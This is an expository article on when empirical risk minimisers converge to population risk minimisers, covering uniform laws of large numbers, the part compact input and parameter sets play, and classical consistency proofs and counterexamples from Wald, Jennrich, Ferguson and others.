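# Convergence of empirical risk minimisers to population risk minimisers, and the role of compact input domains

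## Empirical risk, population risk and three meanings of convergence

Empirical risk minimisation is the method behind most supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from inputs paired with their correct outputs. The program chooses, from a set of candidate models, the one with the smallest average error on these examples. Its users want the error to be small on new examples too. Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics that began in Russia in the 1960s, studies when a small error on the sample leads to a small error on new data. Many of its theorems give conditions under which, as the sample grows, the model that does best on the sample becomes about as good on new data as the best candidate. Many of the proofs assume that the inputs lie in a compact set, which for sets of numbers means one that is bounded and includes its boundary. The role of this assumption depends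 on what one wants to converge.

### The setting and a running example

A sample consists of n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with its label. The standard theory assumes that these are independent draws from one probability distribution P and that future examples come from the same P. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that the theory places no restriction on P itself, so it depends on independence and on P staying fixed. Their example of a violation is drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, and the labelled compounds do not represent any wider population.

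A loss is a number that scores one prediction on one example, smaller being better. For yes/no classification the usual choice is the 0–1 loss: 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Two averages of the loss matter for a model f:

- the population risk R(f), the expected loss on a fresh example from P;
- the empirical risk Rₙ(f), the average loss on the n examples of the sample.

The hypothesis class F is the set of models from which the algorithm chooses. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM), written f̂, is a model in F with the smallest empirical risk. A population risk minimiser, f\*, is a model in F with the smallest population risk; there may be several or none. The difference R(f̂) − R(f\*) is the excess risk of the ERM. The method is consistent if this difference tends to zero in probability, meaning that for every ε > 0, the probability that it exceeds ε tends to zero as n grows.

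Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on the interval [0,1], and the true label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. Let F consist of the threshold classifiers, where the model with threshold b in [0,1] outputs −1 below b and +1 from b upwards. This model errs exactly on the inputs between b and 0.5, so its population risk is |b − 0.5|, and b = 0.5 is the only population risk minimiser. If the sample has the inputs 0.12, 0.31, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.90, every threshold above 0.44 and up to and including 0.58 classifies all five correctly and is therefore an ERM. The worst of these ERMs has population risk 0.08.

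Consistency compares the ERM only with other models in its class, so a class that contains a single useless model is trivially consistent. Wolf (2023), in *Mathematical Foundations of Supervised Learning*, splits the gap in risk between a trained model and the best possible predictor into three parts: an optimisation error, because training may not find the ERM; an estimation error, the excess risk of the ERM; and an approximation error, because the class may lack good models. The convergence theorems concern the estimation error.

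### Why the law of large numbers does not settle it

The empirical risk Rₙ(f) of a fixed model f is an average of n independent draws with mean R(f), so it converges to R(f) by the law of large numbers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a rate when losses lie in [0,1]. The probability that Rₙ(f) and R(f) differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 examples, the empirical risk is within about 0.014 of the population risk with probability at least 95%.

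The ERM depends on the sample, since the algorithm picks the model with the lowest error on it. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random, independently of one another, on 100 examples. Each has population risk 0.5, but the luckiest will typically make only about 34 errors. If we add one classifier with population risk 0.4, the ERM will usually still be one of the random guessers. With 10,000 examples, the luckiest guesser still errs on some 48% of them, so the ERM will almost always be the better classifier. The problem therefore fades as the sample grows when there are 1,000 models, but it may not when there are infinitely many.

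The standard counterexample, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf set out, uses the same uniform inputs and labels as above, but F now contains every function from [0,1] to {−1, +1}. One of these functions memorises the sample by outputting the recorded label at each of the n sample inputs and +1 everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0, so it is an ERM. A fresh input almost never coincides with a sample input, so the memorising classifier errs on the lower half of the interval and its population risk is 1/2. The threshold at 0.5 also belongs to F and has population risk 0, so the excess risk of the memorising classifier is 1/2 for every n.

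In this example, the input domain [0,1] is compact, the loss takes only the values 0 and 1, the labels contain no noise, the draws are independent, and the class contains a perfect classifier. Empirical risk minimisation can still fail because the class is too rich. The good threshold is also an ERM, but minimising the empirical risk does not distinguish it from the other ERMs.

The example also does not contradict the law of large numbers. A classifier that memorises one sample will err about half the time on a new one, as the law predicts. The law fails only for the classifier that memorises the sample used to test it. Wolf gives a simpler version with functions that equal 1 on some finite set of real numbers and 0 elsewhere. Under any continuous distribution, each such function has mean 0, and its sample average is almost surely 0. Yet for every sample, the function that equals 1 exactly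 on the sample points has a sample average of 1.

### The basic inequality

What ERM needs is control of the worst case over the class. Write Δ for the largest gap |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| over all f in F. The excess risk of the ERM then splits into three differences:

R(f̂) − R(f\*) = [R(f̂) − Rₙ(f̂)] + [Rₙ(f̂) − Rₙ(f\*)] + [Rₙ(f\*) − R(f\*)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because f̂ minimises the empirical risk. Each outer bracket is at most Δ. Hence

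R(f̂) − R(f\*) ≤ 2Δ.

If Δ tends to zero in probability, which learning theorists call uniform convergence, then ERM is consistent. Cucker and Smale (2001) prove the inequality as a short lemma in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning*, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, bases his justification of ERM on it.

The derivation is algebra on one given sample. It uses no probability, independence or compactness, which enter only when showing that Δ is small. If no population risk minimiser exists, the greatest lower bound of the risks in F can replace R(f\*). If the optimiser stops at a model whose empirical risk is τ above the minimum, the bound becomes 2Δ + τ. The last bracket concerns the fixed model f\*, so the ordinary law of large numbers is enough to control it. Only the bracket R(f̂) − Rₙ(f̂) requires a bound over the whole class, and only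 in one direction, namely that no model's empirical risk is much lower than its population risk.

For a finite class, Δ is easy to control. Each model has its own set of misleading samples, on which its two risks differ by ε or more. The probability that the actual sample misleads about at least one model is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities. With m models and losses in [0,1], Hoeffding's inequality gives

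P(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ 2m·exp(−2nε²).

For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, setting 2,000·exp(−20,000·ε²) equal to 0.05 gives ε² = ln(40,000)/20,000, so ε is about 0.023. With probability at least 95%, every one of the thousand empirical risks lies within 0.023 of its population risk, and the ERM has excess risk at most about 0.046. For a single model ε would be about 0.014, and for a million models it would be only 0.030, because ε depends on the number of models m only through ln m. It shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it requires four times as many.

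Sterkenburg distinguishes two guarantees that follow from the calculation. The ERM is nearly the best model in its class, and its empirical risk is close to its population risk, so users of a poor class can find out that it is poor. He cautions that the 95% describes the procedure before sampling and does not by itself justify saying that a particular chosen model, with its particular score, has a 95% chance of being good.

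A small Δ guarantees a small excess risk, but a large Δ implies nothing about the ERM's excess risk, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes. The threshold classifiers show how loose the bound can be. For the ERM's threshold to lie more than ε from 0.5, the sample must contain no input in the stretch of length ε on one side of 0.5, and the probability of that is at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. The excess risk is therefore of order 1/n, about 0.0001 for 10,000 examples. With the same number of examples, the empirical risk of the classifier with threshold b = 1 typically differs from its population risk by 0.005, so the basic inequality cannot guarantee an excess risk much below 0.01, which is about a hundred times the actual value.

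The finite-class bound does not apply to thresholds, because there are infinitely many of them. Later theory replaces the number of models with other measures of size, mainly covering numbers and the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way.

### What converges: risks, parameters or functions

Consistency means that the risk R(f̂) approaches R(f\*). The threshold example shows that this is a separate claim from saying that the learned model's parameters converge, or that the learned function approaches the best one at every input.

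There the population risk equals |b − 0.5|, so the risk and the parameter b converge together. The learned function, however, does not converge uniformly. If the ERM has threshold 0.501, it disagrees with the best classifier at every input between 0.5 and 0.501, where one outputs +1 and the other −1. The largest difference between the two functions over all inputs is 2, and it remains 2 for every sample size unless the threshold is exactly 0.5. If the input distribution is changed so that no inputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, every threshold in that range has population risk 0, and the ERM's threshold may keep changing within the range even though its risk converges.

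Neural networks have this ambiguity of parameters. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLU), each of which outputs the larger of its input and zero, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the function unchanged. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* (2019) examines the consequences for training. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove a stronger result in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*. They construct networks whose functions converge uniformly to zero on a compact domain, although any weights that produce those functions must grow without limit. Convergence of functions therefore does not guarantee convergence of weights, and a theorem on convergence of parameters has to assume that the data identify them.

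A condition on the shape of the risk links convergence of risks to convergence of functions. Van der Laan (2026) calls this condition curvature in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*. It requires the excess risk of every model to be at least a positive constant times the model's squared distance from f\*, where distance is the root mean squared difference over the input distribution. A learned function with small excess risk must then be close to f\* on average. Cucker and Smale show that squared loss has this property whenever the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

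Without convexity, the conclusion can fail even in a simple setting. Let the label be +1 or −1 with equal probability for every input, and let the class contain only the two constant models +1 and −1. Both have expected squared loss 2. The ERM is the constant equal to the majority label in the sample, so it keeps switching between the two as the sample grows. Its excess risk is always zero, but the function does not converge. If the class also includes all the constants in between, it is convex, its only population risk minimiser is 0, and the ERM converges to 0.

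Convergence on average still allows large errors at rare inputs. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the average and largest errors of ReLU networks fitted by least squares. They make favourable assumptions, with inputs uniform on the cube [0,1]ᵈ, bounded noise, a smooth target function, bounded weights, and learned functions that cannot become arbitrarily steep. With a suitable architecture, the average error falls at the best possible rate, n to the power −α/(2α + d), where n is the sample size, d is the number of input coordinates and α measures the smoothness of the target. For the least favourable distribution in the same setting, the largest error over the cube falls no faster than n to the power −1/(d + 1). With d = 10 and α = 10, a thousandfold larger sample cuts the average error by a factor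 of 10 and the lower bound on the largest error by a factor of 1.9.

Imaizumi (2023) had already described this difficulty in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, and proposed to remedy it with a corrected form of adversarial training, which fits the network against perturbed inputs. Ding and colleagues show that the problem does not arise for linear models if the inputs vary in every direction, because the average and the largest error then stay within a constant factor of each other. The cube is compact in both cases, so the difference comes from the form of the models.

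### Uniform over what

The term "uniform convergence" is a second source of confusion. In the title of that last paper, Ding and colleagues use it to mean that one function approaches another uniformly over inputs, so the error at the worst input tends to zero. In the basic inequality, it means that the largest gap between empirical and population risk, over all models in the class, tends to zero. Neither kind of convergence implies the other. For example, the threshold class has uniform convergence over models, but its ERM does not converge uniformly over inputs.

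Convergence can also be uniform over distributions. In the weaker version, the largest gap Δ tends to zero for each P, at a rate that may depend on P. In the stronger version, one sample size works for every P. Wolf calls classes with the weaker property Glivenko–Cantelli classes and those with the stronger property uniform Glivenko–Cantelli classes. Sterkenburg includes the stronger requirement in his definition of uniform convergence, as classification textbooks often do. According to *Crash course on learning theory, part 1*, the weaker property gives consistent ERM, and the stronger gives learnability in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense, which requires one sample size for all distributions.

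The memorising classifier illustrates the difference. If the class is still all functions on [0,1], but P puts its inputs on k fixed points with deterministic labels, then every ERM, including a memoriser, has zero risk once the sample contains all k points. ERM is therefore consistent for each such distribution, but the sample size needed grows with k, so no single n suffices for every k. Wolf's version of the "no free lunch" theorem implies that if the inputs are uniform on 20,000 points and the sample has 10,000 examples, any learning algorithm has expected error at least 1/4, averaged over all ways of labelling the points with two labels.

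Researchers disagree about whether users should care about the worst distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) argues that a real task has one distribution, and that the PAC guarantee describes only the upper envelope of the learning curves for all distributions. For some problems, the error falls exponentially fast under each distribution even though no uniform guarantee exists. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) analyses ERM one distribution at a time when some classifier in the class is perfect, and *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where none is. A uniform guarantee is still useful in practice because its constants are known before anyone sees the data. If the constant in a rate depends on P, a user who doesn't know P can't use that rate to work out how much data to collect.

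### Compactness and the three places for it

A set is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it has a finite subcollection that still covers it. By the Heine–Borel theorem, the compact sets in finite-dimensional Euclidean space are exactly the closed and bounded ones. For example, the interval [0,1] is compact, but the open interval (0,1) and the whole real line are not.

We need this definition for one theorem, which states that a continuous function g on a non-empty compact set is bounded and attains its minimum. The regions where g < 1, g < 2, g < 3 and so on are open and together cover the set. Finitely many of them suffice, so g is bounded above, and the same argument for −g shows that g is bounded below. Let m be the greatest lower bound of g, and suppose g never equals m. Then the open regions where g > m + 1, g > m + 1/2, g > m + 1/3 and so on cover the set. Again finitely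 many suffice, so g > m + 1/k on the whole set for some k, which contradicts the choice of m as the greatest lower bound.

If the parameter set is not compact, a minimiser may not exist. Logistic regression on the single example x = 1 with label +1 has loss log(1 + exp(−w)), which falls towards 0 as the weight w grows but never reaches it. If w is restricted to a closed and bounded interval, an ERM exists. Petersen and colleagues find that the same thing happens in networks of fixed size. Some target functions have no best approximation in the class, and the weights of any sequence of networks that approaches the smallest possible error grow without bound. Bounding the weights makes the set of functions closed.

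Proofs can assume that the inputs, the parameters, or the function class itself is compact, and these assumptions have different consequences. Compact inputs make each continuous model bounded, but they don't limit how many models there are or how wildly those models behave, which is why the memorising classifier can exist on [0,1].

A compact parameter set and a loss that is continuous in the parameters ensure that minimisers exist, and the classical consistency proofs are also based on them. For example, *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) assumes that both the input domain and the parameter set are compact. The ERM and the population risk minimiser exist because both risks are continuous on the parameter set. The paper assumes a separate bound B on the model outputs, because the models need not be continuous in the input and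 a compact input domain therefore does not guarantee bounded outputs. With B = 5, for instance, the logistic loss stays between about 0.007 and 5.007.

Cucker and Smale place the assumption on the function class, which they take to be a compact subset of C(X), the space of continuous functions on a compact domain X. The distance between two functions is their largest difference over all inputs. Both minimisers then exist, and finitely many balls of any given positive radius cover the class, which lets them extend the finite-class argument to infinitely many models. They remark that no weaker distance would suffice for the empirical risk. For example, the memorising classifier differs from the constant classifier +1 at only finitely many points, so their mean squared difference is zero, yet the memorising classifier has empirical risk 0 and the constant classifier about 1/2.

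Under joint continuity, the first two assumptions imply the third. *Deep neural network yields regularization for ill-posed inverse problems* (2026) gives the following argument in a lemma for networks with a fixed architecture. A closed and bounded set of weights is compact. If the activation function is continuous, the network's output is jointly continuous in the weights and the input, and this continuity is uniform when the weight set and the input domain are both compact. A small change in the weights therefore changes the output only slightly at all inputs simultaneously, so the resulting set of functions is compact in C(X).

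ERM over the threshold classifiers is consistent, even though the class is not compact under the largest-difference distance. The inputs and parameters both range over the compact set [0,1], but the classifiers are not continuous. Any two distinct classifiers differ by 2 at some input, so no finite number of balls of radius less than 1 can cover the class.

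## Consistency proofs for compact parameter sets, 1933 to 1991

In 1933, before learning theory existed, Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli published a uniform law that applies to the threshold classifiers. For real-valued observations, let F(t) be the probability that an observation is at most t, and let Fₙ(t) be the fraction of the n sample observations that are at most t. The ordinary law of large numbers gives Fₙ(t) → F(t) for each fixed t. By the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, the largest difference between Fₙ(t) and F(t) over all t also tends to zero, with probability one.

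The proof reduces infinitely many values of t to finitely many. If F is continuous, choose 99 points at which it equals 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99. For a large enough sample, Fₙ is within 0.01 of F at all 99 points. Any other t lies between two neighbouring points or beyond the outermost ones. Since Fₙ never decreases, Fₙ(t) is at most its value at the right-hand neighbour, which is at most F(t) + 0.02. The left-hand neighbour gives the matching lower bound, and a finer grid makes the difference as small as we like.

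In the threshold example, the empirical risk of threshold b is the fraction of sample inputs between b and 0.5, which is a difference of two values of Fₙ. The gap Δ is therefore at most twice the largest difference between Fₙ and F, so ERM is consistent. The proof works because Fₙ is monotone and lies between 0 and 1. It does not need a compact set, since t ranges over the whole real line. The loss of a general model is generally not monotone in its parameters, so later proofs used compactness and continuity to extend convergence from finitely many parameters to all of them.

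### Wald's proof for maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimation starts from a family of densities p(z,θ) and chooses the parameter θ under which the observed sample has the highest density. Taking logarithms turns the product of densities into a sum, so the method is ERM with the loss −log p(z,θ). If the data come from p(·,θ₀), the excess risk of θ is the expected value of log[p(Z,θ₀)/p(Z,θ)], the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if θ and θ₀ give the same distribution. If no other parameter gives the same distribution as θ₀, then θ₀ is the only population risk minimiser.

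By the law of large numbers, θ₀ eventually has a higher likelihood than any one rival, and so than any finite number of rivals. The article *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2006) in the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences calls this finite case a cornerstone of the proof that Abraham Wald published in 1949. Wellner (2001), in *Some Uniform Strong Laws of Large Numbers*, gives the extension to a compact parameter set:

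1. Fix a distance ρ and consider all rivals at least ρ away from θ₀. They form a compact set.
2. Around each rival, draw a small ball. For each observation z, take the largest value of log[p(z,θ)/p(z,θ₀)] within the ball. If the ball is small enough, this largest value still has a negative expectation.
3. Finitely many such balls cover all the rivals.
4. Apply the law of large numbers once per ball. For large n, the average of the largest values is negative in every ball, so every rival has a lower likelihood than θ₀, and the estimate must lie within ρ of θ₀.

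Step 2 requires log[p(z,θ)/p(z,θ₀)] to be bounded above by a function of z with finite expectation, but it requires no lower bound. If a parameter value gives an observed value zero density, its loss is infinite, so it cannot minimise the empirical risk. The densities may also be discontinuous in θ, provided they are upper semicontinuous, as the uniform densities on the closed intervals [θ, θ + 1] are. Wald's argument thus controls the empirical risk only from below, which is the direction the basic inequality needs.

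### Jennrich's uniform law

Robert Jennrich needed a law for both directions in 1969, when he studied least squares for curves that are not linear in their parameters. Shi, in *Some Useful Asymptotic Theory*, gives the example of fitting y = αx^θ plus noise. No formula gives the best α and θ, so a proof of consistency has to work with the whole function that the computer minimises. Write ℓ(z,θ) for the loss of the model with parameter θ on the example z, and Θ for the parameter set. Jennrich's law has three conditions:

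- Θ is compact;
- ℓ(z,θ) is continuous in θ for every z;
- |ℓ(z,θ)| ≤ G(z) for all θ, where G(Z) has finite expectation.

Then the largest gap Δ between Rₙ(θ) and R(θ) over Θ tends to zero. Shi traces the law and its proof to Jennrich, while Wellner credits it to Lucien Le Cam's 1953 work.

To prove it, fix ε > 0. Let w(z,θ,r) be the largest change in the loss on z, |ℓ(z,θ′) − ℓ(z,θ)|, over all θ′ within distance r of θ. For each z, w shrinks to zero as r does because the loss is continuous in θ. Since w never exceeds 2G(z), which has finite expectation, the dominated convergence theorem implies that the expectation of w(Z,θ,r) also shrinks to zero. Each θ therefore has a radius r(θ) for which this expectation is below ε.

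The open balls with these radii cover Θ. Because Θ is compact, finitely many of them, with centres θ₁, …, θ_K, also cover it. The ordinary law of large numbers applies to the K empirical risks Rₙ(θₖ) and the K sample averages of w around the centres, so for large n all 2K averages are within ε of their expectations.

Take any θ in Θ, and let θₖ be the centre of a ball that contains it. Then

|Rₙ(θ) − R(θ)| ≤ |Rₙ(θ) − Rₙ(θₖ)| + |Rₙ(θₖ) − R(θₖ)| + |R(θₖ) − R(θ)|.

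The first term is at most the sample average of w around θₖ, which is below 2ε. The second is below ε by the law of large numbers, and the third is at most the expectation of w, which is also below ε. The sum is below 4ε for all θ simultaneously, which proves the uniform law of large numbers.

The number of balls K does not grow with n, but it depends on the unknown distribution through the radii, so the law gives no rate. The law's only restriction on the inputs is that G must have a finite expectation. For predictions θx with |θ| ≤ C, the squared loss is at most 2y² + 2C²x², so normally distributed inputs are allowed. For the power curve with |α| ≤ C and 0 ≤ θ ≤ C, Shi's bound contains |x| to the power 2C, so allowing exponents up to 3 requires inputs with a finite sixth moment. A compact input domain can make such bounds easy to find, but the law does not require one.

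In *Nonlinear Least-Squares Estimation*, Jennrich treated the inputs as fixed numbers. He assumed that the average squared difference between any two candidate curves, taken over the first n inputs, converges uniformly to a continuous function that is zero only when the two parameters are equal. Wu (1981), in *Asymptotic Theory of Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation*, proved that a weaker condition of this kind is necessary for any consistent estimator to exist. For example, suppose the curves are exp(−θx) with θ in [1,2], the inputs are x = 1, 2, 3, …, and the noise is normal with constant variance. The squared differences between two curves have a finite sum, so even infinitely many observations carry only limited information about θ. No estimator can then be consistent, even though the parameter set is compact and the curves are continuous.

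### Which conditions can be weakened

A bounded parameter set is not enough for uniform convergence. Shi's counterexample is the loss x/θ for θ in (0,1]. The gap between its empirical and population risks is the error in the sample mean of x divided by θ, which grows without limit as θ approaches 0. That loss also has no integrable bound, but sin(x/θ) lies between −1 and 1 and is continuous in θ on (0,1], so only compactness is missing. With x uniform on [0,1], its expectation tends to zero as θ approaches 0. But for almost every sample there are values of θ arbitrarily close to 0 at which sin(xᵢ/θ) is nearly 1 for all n observations, so Δ is at least 1 for every n.

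Shi reports that George Tauchen relaxed the continuity requirement in 1985, showing that the loss need only be continuous at each fixed θ with probability one. The 0–1 loss of the threshold classifier is discontinuous at threshold b only if an input equals b exactly, which has probability zero when the inputs have a continuous distribution. Tauchen's condition therefore covers threshold classifiers with such inputs, as well as linear classifiers with many inputs, as long as the weighted sum of the inputs has a continuous distribution for every choice of weights.

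Tauchen also assumed a technical condition that ensures the largest gap within a small ball has a well-defined probability distribution. Newey and McFadden dropped this condition from their widely used statement of the law in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*. Shi restored a condition of this type because the proof that Newey and McFadden cite fails without it. The condition always holds for losses continuous in θ, since the largest gap over a ball then equals the largest gap over a countable dense set of its points.

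### From uniform convergence to convergent minimisers

Uniform convergence makes the excess risk of the ERM tend to zero. For the parameters to converge as well, R must have a well-separated minimiser θ₀, meaning that for every ρ > 0 there is an η > 0 such that R(θ) ≥ R(θ₀) + η for all θ at distance ρ or more from θ₀.

Suppose the optimiser returns a parameter θ̂ whose empirical risk is within τ of the minimum. By the basic inequality, R(θ̂) − R(θ₀) ≤ 2Δ + τ. If 2Δ + τ is below η, then θ̂ is less than ρ from θ₀. So if Δ and τ both tend to zero in probability, the probability that θ̂ is at least ρ from θ₀ also tends to zero. Since ρ was arbitrary, θ̂ converges to θ₀ in probability.

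If Θ is compact and R is continuous with a unique minimiser θ₀, then the minimum is well separated. The parameters at distance ρ or more from θ₀ form a closed, and therefore compact, subset of Θ. If this subset is not empty, R attains its minimum there at some θ₁. Since θ₀ is the only minimiser on Θ, R(θ₁) exceeds R(θ₀), and the difference serves as η. Jennrich's conditions ensure that R is continuous, so together with a unique minimiser they imply that the estimated parameters converge to θ₀. The proof uses compactness both to obtain the finite cover and to separate the minimum.

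The function R(θ) = θ²/(1 + θ⁴) on the whole real line has its only minimum at θ = 0, where it is 0. It rises to 1/2 at θ = ±1 and then falls back towards 0 as |θ| grows. For every ρ > 0, R therefore takes values arbitrarily close to 0 at points more than ρ from the minimum, so no η > 0 is a lower bound for R at those points.

A simple sampling problem has this population risk. Let each example z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be

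ℓ(z,θ) = θ²/(1 + θ⁴) + z·θ²/(1 + |θ|³).

The second term has mean zero. If z̄ is the sample mean of z, the gap between the empirical and population risks is |z̄| times a function of θ that never exceeds 0.53, so the empirical risk converges uniformly over the whole line. When z̄ ≥ 0, the ERM is 0. When z̄ is slightly negative, the empirical risk is lowest near θ = ±2/|z̄|. With 10,000 examples, a typical value of z̄ is −0.01, which puts the ERM near ±200, where the population risk is only 0.000025. As the sample grows, z̄ keeps changing sign, and the ERM alternates between 0 and increasingly distant points while its excess risk tends to zero. Restricting θ to [−10,10] restores convergence, because the ERM is then exactly 0 whenever z̄ is above −0.1.

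### Several minimisers

Many models have more than one population risk minimiser. Redner and Walker (1984), in *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm*, give the example of halibut lengths at a given age, which closely follow a mixture of two normal distributions, one for each sex. Most measurements don't include the sex because determining it is expensive. The model's parameter consists of a proportion, two means and two variances. Exchanging the two components gives a different parameter value but the same density, so the data cannot distinguish the two values.

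Redner (1981), in *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions*, extended Wald's theorem to models in which more than one parameter can give the true distribution. Let Θ be compact, let Θ₀ be the set of all parameters that give the true distribution, and let D be any closed subset of Θ that does not meet Θ₀. Under conditions like Wald's, the highest likelihood in D, divided by the likelihood at a true parameter, tends to zero with probability one. The maximum likelihood estimate therefore eventually lies outside any such D, so its distance from Θ₀ tends to zero. Tanaka and Takemura (2003), in *Strong consistency of MLE for finite uniform mixtures when the scale parameters*, define consistency for mixtures this way.

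The same reasoning applies to any loss under Jennrich's conditions if θ₀ is replaced by the set of all population risk minimisers, which is closed because R is continuous. The parameters at distance ρ or more from this set form a compact set, on which R attains a minimum greater than its overall minimum. The ERM must therefore approach the set of minimisers, but it need not approach any one member, as the earlier example with the two constant models showed.

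The set Θ₀ can also be much larger than a few relabelled copies. If someone fits two normal components to data from one normal distribution, the second component can have proportion zero with any mean and variance, or the same mean and variance as the first with any proportion. The fitted density approaches the true one, but a component's parameters may have no meaning. Redner applied his result to clustering with an unknown number of clusters, where this happens whenever the model has too many clusters.

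### Ferguson's counterexample

The integrable bound can fail even when everything in sight is bounded. Thomas Ferguson gave an example in 1982 in *An Inconsistent Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. The observations lie in [−1,1] and the parameter θ lies in [0,1]. With probability θ, an observation is uniform on [−1,1]. With probability 1 − θ, it comes from a triangular density with its peak at θ and half-width δ(θ). The density on [−1,1] for θ < 1 is therefore

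p(x,θ) = θ/2 + [(1 − θ)/δ(θ)]·max(0, 1 − |x − θ|/δ(θ)),

with δ(θ) = (1 − θ)·exp(1 − (1 − θ)⁻⁴).

At θ = 1 only the uniform density 1/2 remains. As θ approaches 1, the triangle moves to the right and becomes extremely narrow. It moves past every fixed x below 1 and reaches x = 1 only at θ = 0, so p(x,θ) is continuous in θ for every x. Different values of θ give different distributions.

Let m be the largest observation, and take θ = m, which puts the peak of the triangle on it. This observation contributes at least (1 − m)⁻⁴ − 1 to the log-likelihood. Each of the others contributes at least log(m/2), because of the uniform part. With 100 observations and m = 0.9, the total is at least 9,999 − 79 = 9,920. If the true parameter is 0, its log-likelihood is only about −50.

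The largest observation, m, approaches 1 most slowly when the true parameter is 0, and even then 1 − m is of order 1/√n. The single term (1 − m)⁻⁴ is therefore at least of order n², and the average log-likelihood at θ = m tends to infinity. For any fixed a > 0, the density at parameters up to 1 − a is at most 1/δ(1 − a) + 1/2, so the average log-likelihood there is bounded above. The maximum likelihood estimate must therefore eventually exceed 1 − a for every such a, so it converges to 1 whatever the true parameter is.

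The parameter set is compact and the density is continuous in θ, but any function that bounds log p(x,θ) for all θ must be at least (1 − x)⁻⁴ − 1 for x between 0 and 1. Observations close to 1 are common enough to make the expectation of any such bound infinite. Step 2 of Wald's proof then fails at θ = 1, since no ball around that point is small enough. Ferguson's density is not jointly continuous in x and θ at x = θ = 1. If it were jointly continuous everywhere, it would be bounded on these compact sets.

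According to the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences, typical models often violate both Wald's compactness assumption and his integrability conditions. Harald Cramér's 1946 proof avoids these conditions by using derivatives of the likelihood near the true parameter. It shows that some solution of the likelihood equations, which set the derivatives to zero, converges to the true parameter, but not that this solution maximises the likelihood. Charles Kraft and Le Cam found a model that satisfies Cramér's conditions but whose unique maximum likelihood estimate is inconsistent.

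### Replacing compactness

If the loss is convex in θ, the parameter set can be the whole space. Let θ₀ be the only minimiser of R, and take a closed ball of radius ρ around it. On the surface of the ball, R exceeds R(θ₀) by at least some η > 0. Pointwise convergence of convex functions implies uniform convergence on compact sets, so for large samples Rₙ is higher everywhere on the surface than at θ₀. The line segment from θ₀ to any point outside the ball crosses the surface. Since Rₙ is convex and higher at the crossing than at θ₀, it is higher still at the outside point, so no point outside the ball minimises Rₙ.

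This argument needs no integrable bound that holds for all θ at once. Haberman (1989), in *Concavity and Estimation*, gave simplified consistency conditions of this kind for maximum likelihood and related methods. Hjort and Pollard (1993) proved general theorems for convex losses and complained that few people had recognised the principle. For example, logistic regression with a single weight has no ERM on one data point, as the previous section showed. But if the input has a finite mean and its sign sometimes agrees and sometimes disagrees with the label, the population risk has a unique minimiser. The ERM then exists and is close to that minimiser with probability tending to one, even though the weight is unrestricted.

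Compactification, which does not require convexity, adds a point at infinity to the parameter set and requires the loss to be high near that point. *M-estimators and their consistency* (2003) presents Peter Huber's 1967 version. Under Huber's conditions, the average loss outside some compact set eventually exceeds the average loss at θ₀. All approximate ERMs then lie in that compact set, and the finite-cover proof applies inside it. The function θ²/(1 + θ⁴) fails the requirement because its values at distant parameters are close to its minimum.

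The sample median illustrates how weak the conditions can be. It minimises the average of |x − θ|, whose expectation is infinite for some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy. Subtracting |x| from the loss does not change the minimiser, and the difference |x − θ| − |x| lies between −|θ| and |θ|, so its expectation is finite. As θ moves away to infinity, the difference grows like |θ| for every fixed x, so distant values of θ cannot minimise the average. The sample median therefore converges to the population median for every distribution on the real line with a unique median.

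The compact set can also grow with the sample. In a mixture of normal distributions, centring one component on an observation and shrinking that component's variance to zero makes the likelihood infinite, so no maximum exists. A lower limit on the variances prevents this, but the user does not know how small the true variances are. For mixtures of uniform distributions, whose likelihood is also unbounded, Tanaka and Takemura proved that the lower limit on the widths can shrink as fast as exp(−n^d), for any d between 0 and 1, and the estimator remains consistent. With d = 1/2 and 10,000 observations, this limit is exp(−100), far below any width that matters in practice. For other mixtures, including normal ones, *On consistency of the MLE under finite mixtures of location-scale* (2019) proves consistency without requiring a compact set of locations and scales.

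Most of these results assume that the true distribution belongs to the model. Coretto and Hennig (2025) drop this assumption in *Consistency for constrained maximum likelihood estimation and clustering based on mixtures of elliptically symmetric distributions*. Their constrained estimator converges to its population version, the parameter that the same method would give if applied to the true distribution instead of a sample. This is the usual aim in machine learning, where researchers generally don't expect the hypothesis class to contain the exact truth.

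### Newey's characterisation

Jennrich's conditions are sufficient for uniform convergence but not necessary. In *Uniform Convergence in Probability and Stochastic Equicontinuity*, Newey (1991) showed that if Θ is compact and R is continuous, then Δ tends to zero in probability exactly when Rₙ(θ) converges to R(θ) in probability for each θ and Rₙ is stochastically equicontinuous. Stochastic equicontinuity means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for all large n, with probability greater than 1 − ε, Rₙ differs by at most ε between any two parameters within δ of each other.

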